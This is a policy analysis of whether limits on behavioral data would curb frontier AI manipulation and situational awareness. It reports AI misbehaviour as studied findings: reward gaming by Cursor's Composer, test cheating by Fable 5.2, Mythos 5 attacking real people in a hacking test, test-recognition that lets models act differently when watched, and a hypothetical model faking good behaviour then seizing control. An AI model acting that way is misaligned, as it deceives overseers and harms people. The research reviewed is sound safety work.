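# Controlling Access to Live Behavioral Data as a Way to Govern Frontier AI

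## What is live behavioral data, and how does it reach an AI model?

Live behavioral data is the continuously renewed record of what people do, such as what links they click, where their phones go, what they buy, and what they write to each other and to chatbots. Companies have collected such records for decades, largely to sell advertising, and now also use them to build and run AI systems. This may give governments a second way to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The more familiar way is a compute control, a rule that limits or monitors the chips and computing power developers use to train or run a model. The second is a data-flow control, a rule or technical barrier that limits who may collect, buy, move or query behavioral data.

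Four kinds of data-flow control already exist, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Privacy law sets conditions for collecting and using personal information. Data broker regulation covers companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Data localization laws require organizations to store or process data inside a country. Platform access restrictions are the terms of use and technical blocks that keep outside programs from accessing users' activity on a website or app.

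Restricting access to live behavioral data is meant to reduce AI risk by making frontier models worse at manipulating people and less aware of their own circumstances. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgment by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. A salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating the customer, while a doctor who shows a smoker the mortality figures is only persuading. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who can affect it, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Few authors have argued for or against the proposal as a whole, so most of the evidence has to come from work on related questions.

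### Stock and flow

Controlling a stream of data (a flow) gives someone much more power over an AI developer than controlling a fixed collection (a stock). *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, an essay on what countries without frontier models could trade for access to them, explains that once a developer has trained a model on a fixed collection, the knowledge is in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and the owner has nothing left to withhold. A stream keeps changing, so the developer keeps needing new data. The essay's clearest example is Ukraine, which lets American companies train AI on its drone combat videos without handing over the files. A model trained on 2023 footage is less useful under the electronic warfare conditions of 2025, and a center in the Ministry of Defence can change or revoke the terms of access.

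A constantly renewed data stream gives leverage over a model only if a single institution can enforce terms on the data and the model gets worse without it. Data from internet-connected devices renews constantly, but it is scattered across thousands of firms, and no single institution can enforce terms on it. The essay raises the second condition in discussing British health records, where one bulk training run might yield so much that a developer could do without updates for years. The essay is about bargaining, not safety, but the same condition should apply to a regulator, because shutting off a stream of behavioral data has an effect only to the extent that the model gets worse without updates.

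In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured how quickly text from the discussion site Reddit loses its value for training a language model. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 100 megabytes of text from one period and tested how well it predicted the next word in later text. They then calculated how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text has an effectiveness of one half. Effectiveness fell roughly as e^(−μt), with t in years. For Reddit as a whole, μ was 0.084, which gives a half-life (ln 2/μ) of about 8 years. The half-life was 3 years for the world news forum, 4.6 for politics, 67 for relationships and well over 100 for history. The decline was not always smooth. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value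 in 2015 and reached its low point in February 2016, during the American presidential campaign. The companion paper *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) adds that keeping old data in the training set can make a model less accurate.

These figures are for a tiny model and for topics of conversation. Information about one person's whereabouts presumably goes out of date within hours. The differences between topics still matter a good deal, because the way people talk about love and quarrels hardly changes, even though what they talk about changes quickly. If a manipulator mainly needs to know how people quarrel and make up, cutting off live data today would take decades to have much effect.

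### Four routes into a model

Behavioral data can reach a model as training text, as feedback developers turn into a training signal, as information the model draws from retrieval or memory while answering, and through accounts or sensors an agent can read. A woman might produce such data by searching Bing for a television before work, buying one by card at lunchtime, carrying her phone across town to collect it, and asking ChatGPT that evening how to discuss the price with her husband.

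The chat is the most likely of these to become training text. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on their users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. Her search could also become training text. Microsoft's policy at the time listed data from Bing, MSN, Copilot and "interactions with ads" among its sources for AI training. The purchase and the trip leave less text behind. King and colleagues' list of training sources has no separate entry for payments or location, though the broad category of platform data might cover some of it. The simplest way for either to reach the training data is for her to mention it in the chat.

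A user can turn training off, but the choice applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A developer can still remove a record from the dataset before a training run. After the run, deleting the stored chat does not change the model's weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, describes the chatbot Grok as subject to "retroactive model training that cannot be reversed", and in practice that description fits most training.

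Feedback works differently because the model learns from it which outputs get a good reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work. Cursor converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) into reward signals, calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

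A live stream seems harder to replace in this route than in the other one that changes the weights. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it, and that training goes best when the feedback is on the same version of the model that is being trained. Last year's reactions are therefore a poor substitute for live ones. The Cursor team also found Composer exploiting gaps in the reward. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands, and to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Their account doesn't describe any manipulation of users, but a model that finds such gaps might also find that flattery or pressure raises its reward when the reward is a person's reaction.

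If the woman gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training. A developer whose shopping assistant had recommended the television could also use her click on a search result, her purchase and her visit to the shop as feedback, though this is conjecture. Access ends when she stops reacting or when the developer discards the signal before the next update. If the model is updated every five hours, there is very little time to discard it.

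Inference-time access gives a model information while it answers, without changing its weights. Users in the United States can link their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that connects banks to apps, and their transactions then sync automatically. If the woman asks why she is short of money this month, the model can read the payment for the television. A saved memory of the evening's chat may lead ChatGPT to mention the husband again weeks later, and may shape the web searches it runs for her. ChatGPT may also pass her approximate location to a connected app, and her precise location if she has allowed it, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

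With live retrieval, she can withdraw access at any moment, and the model's next answer can't use the source. The chokepoint essay ranks live retrieval far above training data as a source of leverage because the developer needs access again for every query. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* says the company will delete synced account data within 30 days of disconnection, but whatever the model repeated in past conversations stays there until she separately deletes those conversations. They follow her general training setting, so if it allows training, a bank record repeated in a chat may end up in a model's weights.

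An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, can act before she asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes the company's personal agent finding that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checking the shop's price-match policy and starting a refund request once the user approves. With permission to read her email, browser and phone, an agent could combine the records of her search, purchase, trip and chat, which four different companies had held separately until then.

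TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions for Meta's agent Muse to update its files on users and the people they mention every hour. The husband would have a file even if he had never opened the app. Muse also keeps notes on which prompts work on a user. One example in its instructions is someone who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Agents remove names and pass on general lessons, including when nudges persuade best, and Meta uses these lessons to improve the product. Data from one person's accounts can therefore affect the product for everyone. Meta did not dispute the findings, but says that users stay in control and that the data does not go to its advertising system.

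Revoking an agent's permissions stops it from reading more data but does not automatically remove what it has already copied. For example, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT leaves existing chats, saved files and memories in place. When a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may remain visible, and the instructions that TIME reviewed forbid the agent to point this out. The husband cannot stop future reading this way because he has no permission to revoke.

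### The argument that privacy is a safety measure

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, asked *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* The post argues that people worried about AI had wrongly left privacy to others. Its core is short:

- **P1:** To manipulate a person, an AI system needs a good model of that person (the post calls it a "simulation").
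- **P2:** More data about the person gives a better model.
- **Conclusion:** Less data means less manipulation.

The author feared central databases most. Names, phone numbers and device identifiers can link one database to another, and a sufficiently capable AI could assemble the combined record by buying data through shell companies or by hacking. Companies racing each other might also train on private records they had not yet used. The author therefore proposed keeping data out of central databases through distributed storage, models that run on the user's own machine, and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people communicating read the messages. The author claimed only that privacy would help where an AI tries to deceive people or change their preferences, and that it might provide more time.

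Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a shortage of data is what holds the manipulator back. The post's own evidence makes this doubtful. According to the post, humans have talked each other into killing with only a "low-resolution" picture of one another. If that picture is enough, P1 requires very little data, perhaps so little that no privacy rule could withhold it.

Several replies questioned how much privacy can protect an individual. A commenter who had spent years on machine learning for targeted advertising wrote that most people fall into groups, and that a system can match a person to a group and use whatever works on the group. Privacy would then protect someone only if everyone sufficiently similar practiced it too. Another commenter distinguished a model of one particular person from a model of humans in general, which an AI could build from the millions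 who do not guard their data. The author agreed and saw no realistic way to stop general models from improving. This concession greatly narrows the proposal, from protecting the public to protecting what the author called "small pockets of sanity", such as alignment researchers.

Another reply was that additional data brings diminishing returns. Learning curves tend to flatten, so a thirty-year-old who has always used unencrypted messaging may already have given away more than 90% of what a manipulator could use. The number is a guess, but the flattening is plausible. Someone else was reassured that data goes stale as people change their minds. The Reddit half-lives are evidence for this with opinions about the news, but evidence against it with how people talk about their relationships.

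*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* originally cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, as proof that targeting groups shifts their preferences, with large consequences. The writer Gwern replied that experiments on political advertising had shown the firm's data to be far too crude to have any impact, and the author admitted the mistake and removed the sentence. Another commenter objected that one firm's failure does not show that targeting fails, because a company with enough behavioral data can run A/B tests, showing different versions to different people and keeping whichever works. That objection is fair, but it describes a different mechanism from the one in P1, since the tester needs people's live reactions but not a detailed picture of any of them. Cutting off the tester's access to those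 reactions might stop this kind of targeting, but encrypting people's messages would not.

The most awkward reply to P1 applied the Cambridge Analytica example to the author, who had come to believe something false about the firm. A story that suited both the firm's salesmen and its political opponents had produced that belief without anyone needing an accurate model of the author.

Nobody in the thread had experiments on language models to settle the matter, but later researchers do. The following sections use their results to test both premises and to assess whether any of the four data controls could achieve the outcome described in the conclusion. The 2023 argument is only about manipulation. The idea that less behavioral data would also make a model less aware of its own situation needs a separate argument, which comes first.

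## Would less behavioral data make a model less aware of its situation?

Less behavioral data would probably make a model only a little less aware of its situation. Most of a model's awareness of its situation seems to come from published writing about AI and from its own training, neither of which depends much on records of what people do. The main exception is awareness of what the people around the model are currently doing.

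In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2023) described a situationally aware model as one that understands that it is a machine learning model, has some idea of how its developer is training it, and understands the motives and psychology of the people who design and evaluate it. Such a model can use this knowledge to get better scores in training. She called the concept fuzzy and expected researchers to break it down into more specific skills.

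Cotra's main fear was that such a model might end up "playing the training game". Suppose a model tries to get as much reward as possible. While it runs on its developer's servers and the staff can retrain it, the best way to get reward is mostly to be helpful. Once it is in use everywhere and has powers that people can't check, the best way might be to seize the computers that set its reward. A model that can tell these two situations apart could behave well while people are in control and then abruptly stop. She thought the same pattern would hold for many other goals.

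This makes good test results hard to interpret. Suppose larger models need fewer examples of good behavior before they pass a safety test. They might be naturally inclined to be safe, or they might just be quicker to work out what the testers want.

Whether less behavioral data would make a model less aware of its situation depends on what information that awareness requires. A model's knowledge of itself and its training, its ability to recognize a test, and its knowledge of the current world and the people in it come from largely different sources.

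### Knowledge of itself and its training

Developers deliberately teach a model some facts about its situation. Cotra gives the example of a chatbot that says it doesn't know about recent events because its training ended the year before, which is more useful than an invented answer. She also argued that ordinary training encourages this awareness, since a model that understands how people produce and grade its training data can predict that data better. Most of what a model learns about its situation presumably comes from what people have published about AI.

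A 2023 proposal was to remove information from the training data that could help a misaligned model deceive its overseers. To deceive them, the model would have to know that it is a model in training, roughly how training works, how deployment will differ, what its overseers are looking for, and what tools they have for inspecting it. Much of this is in machine learning papers and on the forums where alignment researchers talk. The author guessed that leaving out two such forums and one large collection of papers would remove about 80% of the problem.

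One objection to leaving alignment research out of the training data is that the model couldn't then help with that research, although a developer could check the model for safety first and teach it the research afterwards. Losing so many technical papers might also make the model worse at reasoning. A very capable model might still infer the missing facts from everything else it has read.

Behavioral data did not come into the proposal at all. Nobody learns how training works from where people's phones go or what they buy.

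No published experiment seems to have removed these documents and then measured situational awareness, but two come close. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering can keep a model ignorant of a subject, using a fairly harmless stand-in for biology related to biological weapons. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

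The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, and their other abilities did not seem to suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the missing subject, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the researchers put it in the prompt. The researchers made a test of 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract of the right biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject prevented this, but no defense worked when the researchers combined the abstract with further training on the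 subject.

Information about a model's own situation would be even harder to keep out of its prompts than information about biology. Developers often begin each conversation with instructions that describe what the model is, and anyone who asks a model to work on AI software has to show it some of that software.

The second experiment removed the relevant subject from the training data but did not measure the model's awareness of its situation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI, including fictional evil machines such as HAL 9000, but kept basic knowledge about AI. The filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data, which gives a rough idea of how common such material is. They trained other models on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

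They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would let the model avoid a shutdown. Only some of the scenarios resembled those in the synthetic documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
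| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but giving the model good examples helped much more, and that advantage remained after post-training. The models were small and answered two-option questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models. The figures also measure what a model tends to do rather than what it knows about its situation. Still, they suggest that letting a model read about an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it works better than keeping the model from ever encountering the question.

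O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies. If so, filtering might keep a model from learning the details of a particular monitoring method, a use that Tice and colleagues also say could still be worthwhile. It would be much less likely to keep a model from learning that it is an AI and that people are training it.

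In either case, the documents to remove are mostly papers, news, fiction and forum posts. A limit on data about clicks, purchases and locations would leave them in place. If the limit also covered social media, it might remove what people write there about a model after its release. Cotra mentions that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney could search the web for information about itself and recognize a user as someone who had tweeted about it. A platform could block that kind of search, but the chatbot could still read about itself in the news.

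### Recognizing a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test as a test, more than any other part of situational awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best within each of the three closed-source families, and developers have released stronger models since.

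Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every case. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one.

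For this reason, the figures for individual models need careful interpretation. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how these choices changed, for better or worse. Anthropic reported a less demanding measure for the earlier Mythos Preview, which privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

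Flagging a high percentage of tests doesn't prove that a model can recognize them, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would flag 100%. This is why it matters that *EvalDetectBench* mixes tests with real use. Even so, if a model is always suspicious, it is hard to know how it would behave without the suspicion. Overseers can also monitor a model in use, typically by having another frontier model review its actions and written reasoning, but this is getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

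It is unclear how much merely recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the reverse of what Cotra feared. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

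In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same change, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's despite seeming to disagree, because the added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. The experiment took a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

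Live behavioral data might make a model more aware of its situation by showing it what ordinary use looks like. A model needs some idea of this to notice that a test looks odd. King and colleagues found that six large developers appear to train on users' chats by default. If a privacy rule stopped them, their future models might have a vaguer idea of how real users behave. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, and most of the evidence suggests that the effect would be small.

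Evaluation awareness can grow without any new information about users. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which it emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Some clues also come from the assistant's behavior rather than the user's. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, models from every family judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, mainly because of how the assistant wrote.

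Models learn about particular tests from published text. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognized a well-known benchmark, and explains that the answers to such benchmarks leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, none of which are behavioral records.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. This suggests that whatever developers need for this ability isn't scarce.

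Even if real chats turn out to matter, old ones would probably be enough. Collections of them are already public, and Li and colleagues used several. The way people ask chatbots for help presumably doesn't change much from month to month. Limiting live data would therefore take a long time to make a model worse at recognizing tests. It might also make tests easier to recognize, since developers build some of them from real user traffic.

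### Knowledge of the world and the people around it

During Cotra's talk, an audience member asked whether developers could keep a model from knowing whether it was still in training. Cotra thought this was worth trying but hard. To convince a model in 2025 that it was 2023 and it was still in training, a developer would have to remove every sign of what the model had since done in the world, such as the money it had made. She also thought the line between training and deployment mattered less than how much control people still had, since developers can retrain a deployed model.

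Some of a model's information about its situation is stored in its weights and slowly goes out of date, as text about world news did in the Reddit experiments by Valavi and colleagues. But a limit on behavioral data would not stop a model with a search engine from reading today's news, or a model on a company's server from checking the date.

The limit would matter for facts about particular people. Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and can read the staff's email and calendars. It could learn that the engineer who reviews its changes is away until Monday. The agent could not have learned this in pretraining, and filtering its training data would not hide it, because even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information given to them in context. Removing the agent's access to the calendar would hide the engineer's absence until someone mentioned it in a message to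 the agent.

A limit on behavioral data can reduce this kind of knowledge if it applies to what a model reads while it works. A rule that covered only training data would leave most of it unaffected. Even under a strict limit, the agent would still have the date, the news and the company's code, which might be enough to work out that it is in real use.

There is a good case that situational awareness is mostly here to stay anyway, because deployed models need it. A programmer will give a coding agent the whole project and its history, since the agent does much worse without them. In 2023, when models mostly saw short pieces of text, Cotra expected developers to give them more and more information because it would make them more valuable. Agents with access to their users' accounts are a step in that direction. On this view, it makes sense to hide a model's situation from it in tests and a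 few dangerous settings, but there is little hope of doing so elsewhere.

That seems right about what developers and their customers will choose if nobody stops them. A limit could still work, but it would take away the same information that makes an agent useful.

A less aware model isn't necessarily safer, either. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. A model with less information about the people around it might make this mistake more often. Better information might not have prevented the attack, though, because Mythos 5 frequently went ahead even in situations where,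 when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

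## How much does data about a person help a model persuade that person?

In the largest experiment so far, giving a model data about the person it was talking to made it about 0.4 percentage points more persuasive, while the average conversation moved people by about 9 points. This result only weakly supports the 2023 LessWrong argument that an AI system needs a good model of a person to manipulate them. Smaller experiments have found much larger effects, no effect, and in one case a negative effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they measured persuasion. Some of it also seems to depend on whether the data is relevant to the decision.

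A percentage point (pp) here is one point on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. Personalization means using information about a person to adapt a model's output to them. Most of these experiments measure persuasion rather than manipulation specifically, because they record whether people changed their answers but not how the model persuaded them.

### The largest experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations could run from 2 to 10 turns and took 9 minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement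 between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

The researchers decided at random whether a model would use personal data, and they tried three ways of using it:

- They put the participant's initial score, and the participant's own written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on successful conversations, about half of which came with the score, the explanation and nine more facts about the participant: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to them.
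- They gave the same information to a reward model, which here means a model that scores possible replies by how much it expects them to change the person's mind. At each turn it picked the best of at least 12 candidates.

Averaged over all three methods, personalization added 0.43pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1pp in any of the studies. Other changes to the models did a good deal more:

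| Change | Compared with | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The same kind of conversation without personal data | +0.43pp |
| Ten times more training compute | The trend across 17 models | +1.59pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction only to be as persuasive as possible | +2.29pp |
| Reward model on open-weight models | The same models without it | +2.32pp |
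| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | +3.50pp |

If the trend for compute is right, personalization increased persuasion by a little less than doubling the training compute would (10^(0.43/1.59) ≈ 1.9). But the trend is much less clear among the models that large developers had already prepared for release, where ten times more compute added only 0.32pp, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differ in post-training, the training that follows a model's first large training run and shapes how it behaves.

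The reward model helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), from about 6pp to about 9pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the large developers' own models, it added only 0.63pp on average. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so it learned from other people's reactions and could work without any information about the person being persuaded.

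Of the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Two other instructions called for a kind of tailoring, either fitting the case to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. This is separate evidence that tailoring contributes little, since it doesn't depend on which personal data the researchers chose to collect.

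The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share from 78% to 62%. In the open-weight models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. False claims don't seem to explain the gains, because a large Llama model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a model that persuades people while telling them falsehoods is close to manipulating them, and it needs no personal data to do so.

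A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The follow-up measured the whole effect and did not isolate the part that came from personal data. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved people by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

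Personalization may have had a small effect partly because the models without personal data soon got similar information from what participants typed. Somebody arguing about immigration quickly reveals what they think and why. If so, the 0.43pp effect is the benefit of having information in advance that participants would mostly have revealed anyway. A data-flow control would face the same problem, because a model denied the profile would still receive everything the person typed.

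### Larger effects, measured differently

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2%. This figure is not the effect of personalization, although people often cite it that way.

In the experiment, 900 people debated online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side at random. Each person's opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and half of the opponents of each kind received six facts about the person they were debating, taken from a short survey: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

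The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it includes everything that GPT-4 does better than an ordinary debater. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but neither result was distinguishable from zero. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of personalization. That difference is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper reported it as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed in *Author Correction* (2026). They now write that the comparison can't establish any advantage from personalization. It also can't rule out a large one, since there were only 150 debates of each kind.

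An increase in odds also tends to sound bigger than the same change in percentage points. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The same increase in odds can produce different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting share. If half of the participants would have ended above some level of agreement, raising the odds by 48.7% brings that share to about 60%. If only a tenth would have, the share rises to about 14%.

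In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on a scale from 1 to 5 than human opponents did. That is 9% of the scale's 4-point range, or roughly 9pp. An average conversation had about the same effect in the larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, although they compared it with no conversation at all. The two experiments don't contradict each other. A chatbot moved people by a noticeable amount in both, and the part that personal data contributed was small in the larger experiment and too uncertain to judge in the smaller one.

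The misreading has affected later research. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and calls this a consensus. The researchers then personalized the text in every model condition, so their experiment could not test the claim.

Studies that personalize every message can easily mistake the model's general persuasiveness for an effect of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from Lin and colleagues. An analysis of three experiments on political persuasion identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment, which included people who received unpersonalized answers, found no significant difference between the personalized and unpersonalized versions. Pooling the literature doesn't help yet. *A Meta-Analysis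 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how language models compare with human persuaders, and only one, from GPT-4's debates, involved personalization.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues used psychological traits instead of demographics in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants rated which of each pair was more effective for them and took a personality test. For each standard deviation of extraversion, preference shifted by 0.40 standard deviations toward the extraverted advertisement. The shift was 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had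 none in either study. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

This is good evidence that people like advertisements that suit them, but weaker evidence that such advertisements change minds, because participants could prefer an advertisement without thinking better of the iPhone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has a similar limitation, since its participants rated how persuasive they found political advertisements. The iPhone study also compared an advertisement written for the participant's personality with one written for the opposite personality, so part of the preference may be dislike of the mismatched advertisement. However, Matz and colleagues used other measures in their later studies, and across all four of their studies, with 1,788 participants in total, they found that personalized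 messages had more influence than non-personalized ones.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measures the benefit of matching an appeal to its reader separately from the harm of mismatching it. Participants saw six appeals from cancer charities, half written by humans and half by GPT-4.5, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with quite different characteristics.

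Their two experiments had different results. In the first, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals, which were aimed at the wrong kind of person, raised less. In the second, with 642 people, each personalized appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, about a quarter of a cent more than the 11.1% for a generic appeal. A mismatched appeal received 11.0%.

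The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments, but the human writers were different. In the first experiment, people trained in behavioral science wrote for all sorts of audiences. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves, with a prize for the best appeals. The new writers may account for the gain, though Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI appeals in how much personalization helped. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalized appeals almost exactly as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The effect on donations may be real, but there is little sign that the model used the personal data well.

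### Whether the data bears on the decision

Two experiments from 2026 used GPT-5.4 and the same general approach, linking an argument to the person's life, but reached opposite results.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, a task with no correct answer. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its argument to their values and to facts such as their age, occupation, income and household. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking were twice as high. Matching the AI's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

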